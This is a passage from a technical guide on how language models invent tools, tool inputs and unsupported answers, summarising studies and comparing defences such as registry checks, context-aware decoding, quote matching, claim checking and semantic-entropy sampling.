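A model may also try to call a tool that the application doesn't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models decline requests when they lack the right tool. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. In one set of requests, the prompt offered no tools, and a model failed if it invented a tool and its output, such as a clock function and a time of day. In the other set, the prompt offered one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question, and a model failed if it used that tool or invented a more suitable one.

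They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools through reinforcement learning. One had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other made calls directly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failed, no tool offered | Failed, irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |

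Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised both failure rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning itself, not with reinforcement learning in general.

The effects of reasoning and tool use are hard to separate in the table's comparison, because the reasoning version also learned the tool tasks much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28 for the direct version. A model that has learned to rely more on tools may also call them more often when none fits. The effect of reasoning was also small in some newer models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its failures with no tool from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from about 12 requests to 16. With an irrelevant tool, however, they rose from 36.2% to 56.8%.

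An instruction not to use any tool not given in the prompt barely lowered the reasoning version's failure rates, to 87.5% and 98.9%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced them to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.34. The instruction was tested on one small model that invented tools unusually often, so other models may follow the instruction better.

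An application doesn't need the model's cooperation to stop an invented tool from running. It can compare each call with its registry, the list of tools that exist and the inputs each one accepts. In Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, the check has three parts:

- The tool's name is in the registry.
- The call contains every required input and none that the tool does not declare.
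- Every value has the right type and falls within any stated range or list.

Iyer sent ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke invalid tool calls, through each of two interfaces. The models named nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote calls as plain text, and three times when the provider's interface enforced the tools' formats. All three of those calls came from two small open models. Because the prompts were adversarial, the counts don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. Part of the difference may come from refusals, since Claude Opus 4.8 made no call on 70% of the prompts with the enforced interface.

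The registry check rejects every call to an invented tool by definition. Much ordinary software does the same, because it has no code to run for a tool that doesn't exist. The check does not help if the model only describes the invented tool and its output in the final answer, because there is no call to inspect.

Invented input names are similarly easy to catch. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a model asked for page 5 of a discussion board using an input called "page_size", which the tool rejected with an error. After two more calls, the model replied that the list was unavailable. The reply was unhelpful but contained no invented discussions.

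### Invalid calls in coding logs

Logs from coding assistants show how often calls fail in this visible way. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Every call depends on assumptions about its environment, for example that a file exists or that a module contains a particular function. The paper classifies a call as hallucinated if at least one of those assumptions is false when the model makes the call.

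By this definition, 9,595 of 120,801 calls were hallucinated, or 7.9%. About 43% of these were based on a wrong file or folder, 42% on a missing software module or function, and 15% on a wrong input format or editor state. Few of them put false content in an answer; most are closer to a programmer guessing a file's location and getting an error.

At least one such call appeared in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Much of that gap may come from length, because failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16. The rates per call, calculated from the published counts, are much closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones.

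Shan and colleagues searched the logs for errors to find candidates, which people then checked. A call with a wrong input that the tool accepts produces no error, so it isn't counted. The 7.9% therefore doesn't measure how often a model looks up the wrong thing and gets a normal-looking result.

They also built a program that checks a call's assumptions against the actual files before the call runs. On a test set of 2,508 calls, 94% of its warnings were right, and it caught 72% of the hallucinated calls. It missed many cases where it could not infer the assumption from the call's text, such as certain command options. Blocking the calls it flagged mainly saved time, as one would expect for mistakes that already produced an error. In 79 live tasks, blocking reduced running time by 15.8%, but the assistant solved 48 tasks with or without it.

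### Real tools with invented inputs

Invented values are more dangerous than invented names because the tool may accept them. In an example from *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a user asks an assistant to schedule a project meeting with Sarah but gives no date, time or length. The model fills in 28 April 2026, 14:00 and 30 minutes. All three values have the right format, so a calendar tool would book the meeting.

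*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory assistant that invented a search input without anyone seeing an error. A user asked about quality failures at the bonding station, whose database code was S4. The assistant searched for "BOND-1", a code that did not exist, and the database returned no rows. The assistant then reported that the station's quality was excellent, with no recorded failures. In fact, the station had the highest failure rate on the line that week.

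The statement that there were no recorded failures is faithful to the tool result, as faithfulness was defined earlier. The database correctly returned nothing for BOND-1, and a check that compared the answer with the returned rows would find no conflict. The statement is false because the model searched for a station that doesn't exist instead of the real station the user asked about. Better data would not have helped, since the data were already correct. A grounding instruction would not have helped either, because the model had based its answer on the result.

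Chethan, who works at Siemens, then tested Qwen3-32B on 72 questions about simulated operations in six industries. With free-text inputs, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. It ran at zero temperature, so random sampling did not cause these errors. Only 14 questions produced correct results.

The number of false reassurances is less certain. Chethan's text attributes 27 empty results to invented identifiers, but the results table lists 27 empty results in a separate group, with valid queries. They can't both be right if each question appears in the table only once.

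Gurram's experiment with altered inputs better shows how much a wrong input matters. After the model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one value with another valid one, such as changing London to Manchester, and compared the outcome with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%.

Many of those runs contained no working call that the change could affect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, errors rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models had solved 277 of these tasks in the unaltered runs but got 186 of those wrong after the change. It was rare for a model to notice that the result was for the wrong city or patient and repeat the call. Because this subset depends on what happened after the change, these figures are not a clean estimate for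 all tasks.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that most kinds of input error reduced task success by over 12%, while choosing the wrong tool reduced it by less than 8%. A larger model may not solve the problem, because the larger models tested coped much better with empty inputs but hardly better with wrong values.

Checking inputs against a registry can stop invented values if the registry lists every valid one. When Chethan restricted the station input to the codes S1 to S6 and attached information about each station, invented identifiers fell from 43% to zero. Chethan acknowledges that the list alone would probably have prevented most of them. If a model still submits an invalid code such as BOND-1, the application can return an error listing the valid codes, and the model can try again with one of them, such as S4.

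The check cannot stop the model from choosing S3 instead of S4, because both are valid. In a related test, Iyer scripted 400 calls that gave one tool the inputs meant for another. The registry check accepted 61 because their inputs were also valid for the tool being called. A leave lookup has the same weakness, since every employee number in the company is a valid input. If the assistant enters a colleague's number, the lookup returns that colleague's real balance.

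Catching that error requires comparing the call's input with the user's request. Gurram suggests checking that the city or patient is the same in both. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of conversations that involve tool calls, is stricter and counts a value as invented unless the conversation states it explicitly. Even a correct airport code fails if the user gave only the city. This rule would also flag S4 and BOND-1, because the factory user mentioned neither.

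The model doesn't need to supply some inputs itself. The staff assistant can take the employee number from the login session, so the model has no chance to invent one. Only the user knows the right date and time for the meeting with Sarah, so the application should ask before booking it.

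## Methods that enforce or check grounding

A program can reject an invalid tool call with certainty because it compares the call with a complete list of valid tools and inputs. No such list exists for the sentences of an answer, so developers can instead change how the software picks each word, or check the finished answer against the source or other answers from the same model.

### Context-aware decoding

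In context-aware decoding, the model computes its token scores twice at every step, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. The software then favors tokens that the passage made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each candidate token y in proportion to

`p(y | passage, question)^(1+a) / p(y | question)^a`

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

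Suppose the handbook page allows three days of carry-over, but the model learned five. With the page in the prompt, "three" has a probability of 0.45 and "five" has 0.55, so greedy decoding picks "five". Without the page, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. With a = 1, "three" scores 0.45² / 0.05 = 4.05 and "five" scores 0.55² / 0.95 = 0.32, which gives "three" a probability of about 93% after rescaling. The page made "three" nine times as probable, and the formula applies that factor a second time. Unlike the temperature formula, this formula can change which token ranks first.

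The method guarantees only this shift in the scores. The model can still produce a word that appears nowhere in the passage.

Shi and colleagues tested the adjustment on questions whose passages had a random name in place of the correct answer. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer to 9.6% of them with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. FLAN-T5 11B, a model trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, because it already followed the passage on most questions.

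In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found losses instead of gains on somewhat newer models. They first recorded each model's answers without a passage, then supplied a correct passage where the model had been wrong and a false one where it had been right. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, with 400 questions in each condition and a = 1.

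| Model | Correct passage: greedy | Correct passage: context-aware | False passage: greedy | False passage: context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 21.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 70.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 66.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Much of the loss with correct passages came from answers that were too long or too short. The formula also changes the score of the stop token, so Llama 3 kept copying the passage after giving the answer, while Qwen cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact-match scoring counts both as wrong. AdaCAD, a 2025 successor, adjusts the parameter a at every step according to how much the passage changes the probabilities. It did less damage, but it never beat greedy decoding when the passage was correct.

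### When the passage is false or silent

The formula does not account for whether the passage is right. For example, the passage might misprint "5" as "50" when the model has learned the correct number. With the same probabilities as before, greedy decoding would give "5", but the adjusted scores would give "50" a probability of 93%.

Jiang and colleagues propose a version that can also favor the model's memory. The software strengthens the passage's influence when the model's top token is more probable with the passage than without it, and weakens that influence otherwise. Correct answers despite a false passage rose to between 16% and 33%, so the false passage still misled the model in most cases. Jiang and colleagues report no loss of performance elsewhere, but Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, a standard test with correct passages. The method also conflicts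 with a strict grounding instruction, because a model that answers correctly despite a false passage is not answering from the supplied text.

Shi and colleagues note that if the passage does not contain the answer and changes no probabilities, the formula's adjustment cancels out. An invented answer such as "five days until 31 March" then stays exactly as likely as before.

In practice, a related passage usually changes the probabilities. Suppose the model correctly remembers the carry-over limit as "five", with a probability of 0.60, and gives "ten" 0.10. Adding a page on booking leave that mentions ten days' notice changes these to 0.50 and 0.30. Greedy decoding still picks "five". With a = 1, "ten" scores 0.90 and "five" 0.42, so the assistant gives the notice period as the carry-over limit.

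Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, report cases in which context-aware decoding gave a wrong answer. Asked when the United States normalized relations with China, a model correctly answered 1 January 1979 without a passage. When given a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978, it answered 1978 under both ordinary and context-aware decoding. In another case, the passage named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore. Ordinary decoding gave his name, but context-aware decoding and two of its successors gave Richard Harris, the first actor.

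Tao and Agrawal's remedy compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passage at each step. If they are close and the model is confident without the passage, the software uses the token the model would have picked without it. Otherwise it uses the passage, with a context-aware adjustment only if the model is unsure. Under greedy decoding, if every step takes the first route, the answer is identical to the one the model would give without the passage. The method can therefore preserve an invented rule as well as a correct memory. Tao and Agrawal tested this protection only on questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently on its own, so their results don't show how often the method preserves inventions.

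*Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) also reports that, for questions about images, contrasting with a single passage works well when retrieval is good but significantly worse as retrieval deteriorates.

### Combining the formula with a grounding instruction

A developer who uses context-aware decoding has to decide whether to put the grounding instruction in both prompts, the one with the page and the one without. If both include it, the model might abstain with probability 0.90 and answer "five" with probability 0.10 when it has no page. Given the page on booking leave, which doesn't contain the answer, it might abstain with probability 0.60 and answer "five" with probability 0.40, because models often abstain less when they have some text. Greedy decoding would then abstain. Context-aware decoding scores abstention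 at 0.60² / 0.90 = 0.40 and "five" at 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.60, so the assistant invents the answer.

If the question-only prompt omits the instruction and the model would answer "five" to it with probability 0.90, the same calculation favors abstention by about 20 to 1. The inputs are invented, but the ratio follows from the formula and suggests leaving the instruction out of the question-only prompt.

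All these methods need the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each step, so they generally require an open model on the developer's own server. They also need a second computation for every token. Methods that change the model itself, such as SPARK from Li and colleagues, need even more access. SPARK trains a small add-on that raises or lowers the contribution of the model's stored knowledge as the model generates text. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the average score on six question sets from 75.1 to 75.9, where 100 is a perfect word match. Three methods that intervene by fixed rules scored between 61.0 and 74.1, below plain retrieval.

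### Quotes that a program can find

In quote matching, the model returns an exact quotation along with its answer, and a program searches for the quotation in the retrieved text, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If the search fails, the application withholds the answer or tries again. This method works with any model because it needs only the retrieved text and the finished answer. A stricter version shows the user only text copied from the retrieved text, or a fixed message if that text doesn't answer the question.

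A successful match guarantees only that the quoted words exist in the source, not that they answer the question, support the model's conclusion or are true. The assistant could answer a question about carry-over with "ten days" and quote "Staff must give ten days' notice", and the quotation would pass.

A quotation can also mislead by stopping early. If the handbook reads "Staff may carry over three days only with written approval", a quotation of the first six words matches the source exactly but omits the condition. The application can reduce this risk by displaying the whole sentence with a link to the page. Very short quotations are weak evidence because a string such as "5 days" may appear on many pages in unrelated contexts.

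These methods can also block a correct answer, as with the employee who is entitled to 27 days. No page contains her total, so an assistant that may only copy can't give it. If the assistant quotes the rule and calculates the total, matching the quote against the source confirms the rule but not the arithmetic. A program that rejects every number missing from the source would reject the correct 27.

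Simple string checks work best when the list of forbidden or permitted terms is finite. In Indukuri and Agrawal's résumé system, a program uses a list of 257 cloud and on-premise services to catch providers that the model added when it rewrote a past job. Because some names are ambiguous ("Lambda" is both an Amazon service and a Python keyword), the program acts only if it finds an explicit provider name or at least two service names. A separate check counted a change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst" as invented content. Indukuri and Agrawal consider this a likely false alarm, but an employer might consider the new title invented.

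### Checking each claim against the source

Support checking compares the meaning of the answer with that of the source, instead of matching strings. A language model or a smaller trained classifier splits the answer into claims and decides whether the source supports each one. Suppose the handbook lets staff carry over three days until 31 January, and the assistant answers "You can carry over three days until 31 March, and your manager must agree". The handbook supports the three days, contradicts the date and doesn't mention the manager's agreement. The application can remove the last two claims, generate a new answer or abstain.

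Even a perfect checker would guarantee only that an answer is faithful to its source. It would still approve "50 days" from the mistyped page and the factory assistant's report of no quality failures, which was based on a search for a nonexistent station. Real checkers make mistakes, so in practice the method only estimates faithfulness, with some error rate.

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, measured such error rates on answers that misreport a tool's result. Their October 2026 dataset contains 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them for testing. They created many of the faulty examples by changing the tool's result but keeping the original answer. In one, the answer gives a converted color's red value as 184, but the altered result gives 95. They also collected 9,163 answers from four fairly small models that had received real tool results. They list 2,155 faulty answers from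 these models, or 24% if both counts describe the same set. About a third of the faulty answers only left out something the user needed.

The table shows how well four detectors found three kinds of error. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right. If the two shares were equal, a score of 55 would mean that the detector missed 45% of the errors and that 45% of its warnings were wrong.

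| Detector | Contradicts the result | Adds unsupported content | Refers to an action no tool can perform | Locates the faulty words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 55.2 | 68.9 | 59.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 55.8 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on RAGTruth | 70.5 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 79.0 |

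The small model trained on the same dataset did far better than the large models given only instructions. When trained instead on RAGTruth, which contains answers written from documents, the small model was much worse at locating the faulty words in tool answers. A checker built for retrieved pages may therefore not work for tool results.

The scores in the bottom row probably overstate how well the detector would work in live use. The training and test examples came from the same process, so the detector could learn traces of that process. In an early version, 99% of the examples that referred to an impossible action contained the phrase "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues removed this clue and corrected a similar one in answer length, but others may remain. They also kept only test examples whose labels at least two of three judge models accepted, which probably removed some hard cases.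 The last column counts only errors whose type the detector had identified correctly.

Omissions need a separate check, because a missing fact leaves no claim to test. With instructions only, GPT-4o scored 57.2 at detecting them.

### False alarms and retries

About 55% of ToolHACE's test answers are faulty, probably a much higher share than in most live systems. Suppose a checker flags 90% of faulty answers and 5% of good ones. On the test set, 96% of its warnings would be right. But if only 5% of the staff assistant's answers were faulty, an application that withheld every flagged answer would block 45 faulty answers and about 48 good ones out of every 1,000.

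Generating a new answer after each warning saves some of the good answers but gives fabrications more chances to pass the check. Suppose the handbook has no answer, the model invents one on every attempt, and the checker misses 10% of inventions. Over three independent attempts, an invented answer has a 27% chance of getting through. As with looped answers, retrying after a zero-temperature answer requires changing the prompt or switching to random sampling. Indukuri and Agrawal add the checker's feedback to the prompt and, after three failed retries, combine the best output with the original text. A question-answering system has no original answer to restore, so it should abstain after one or two failures.

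### Detection by repeated sampling

Repeated sampling checks answers without comparing them to a source. The application asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, groups the answers by meaning and treats disagreement as a warning. "Five days" and "You can carry over 5 days" belong to the same group.

A common measure of the disagreement is semantic entropy:

`SE = − sum_k p_k ln p_k`

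Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. If six of ten answers are "five days", three are "three days" and one is "ten days", the entropy is 0.90. If all ten agree, it is zero. A low value means only that the model answers consistently, not that its answers are true or supported.

Repeated answers at zero temperature are nearly identical, so comparing them gives almost no warning of a fabrication. A developer can still show the user the zero-temperature answer and compare separate samples drawn at a higher temperature to check it.

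A consistent error can pass an agreement check at ordinary temperatures too. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95 and one other answer has the remaining 0.05, all ten samples give the wrong answer 60% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.997, and all ten samples give it 97% of the time.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the bank BNY, measured how common this is. It tested four language models on seven sets of questions, with ten sampled answers per question in most tests. Among questions that a model answered with hallucinated content, the share whose samples all fell into one group, and so had zero semantic entropy, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

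Some of the agreement may come from the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped answers with similar lists. They note that one wrong digit on a check can change the extracted amount without changing the overall meaning much. Answers that differ only in a digit or a year could therefore end up in the same group. For leave balances and prices, comparing the extracted numbers directly would be safer.

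Token probabilities can reveal some hidden errors, because the model may have been unsure at the decisive word even when all ten answers agree. Among these unanimous answers, hallucinated ones typically had more uncertain tokens than sound ones on six of the seven question sets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the set, looked more certain than the typical sound answer.

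Pawar and colleagues scored each method by the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a stronger warning than a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance. On SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage, semantic entropy scored 0.45 for GPT-4.1-mini. A classifier trained on both kinds of signal scored about 0.76. Its most informative feature was answer length, perhaps because SQuAD expects short answers. The classifier also needs training examples labeled by people or another model.

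### The temperature for drawing samples

Pawar and colleagues repeated the test at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 and found no single best setting. The scores below are averages for the trained classifiers.

| Question set | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous questions | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.634 | 0.706 |

For HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples formed one group fell from 89% to 79% as temperature rose, which gave the classifiers more disagreement to use. Extra variation did not help for AmbigQA, which includes questions with several acceptable answers. Disagreement about these questions is not a sign of fabrication. For example, one asks how many members a criminal jury has, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

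Each of these sets has only about 200 questions, so the exact best temperature is uncertain. The experiment also didn't test temperature zero, so it didn't directly measure repeated greedy decoding. A developer whose hosted model ignores the temperature setting can still collect samples at the provider's default, but can't adjust how much they vary.

### Access, cost and remaining errors

The table compares the methods as a developer would meet them. The costs are for one answer and leave out setup.

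| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Effect on good answers | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Token probabilities at every step | A second computation per token | Can replace a correct answer or cut it short | False passages, and inventions that a silent passage leaves unchanged |
| Quote matching | Source and answer text | A text search and a few more tokens | Rejects paraphrased quotations, and deductions if every number must match | Real quotations that don't answer the question |
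| Support checking | Source and answer text, plus a checker | At least one more model run | Withholds answers after false alarms | Missed errors, false sources and searches for the wrong thing |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers, sometimes with token probabilities | About ten more answers | Flags questions with several valid answers | Errors that the model repeats consistently |

Because the text search takes less computation, it makes sense to run it first and use a model-based checker only on answers that pass. The required status line that worked well after tool failures also adds little computation, and it catches a missing value before the model writes an answer around it. Repeated sampling is most useful where the application has no source to check against, or where a tool returned nothing usable. It can expose an invented account balance, because the samples will probably give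 different numbers, but it will miss a garbled string such as "#Zx!!" if the model copies it into every sample.
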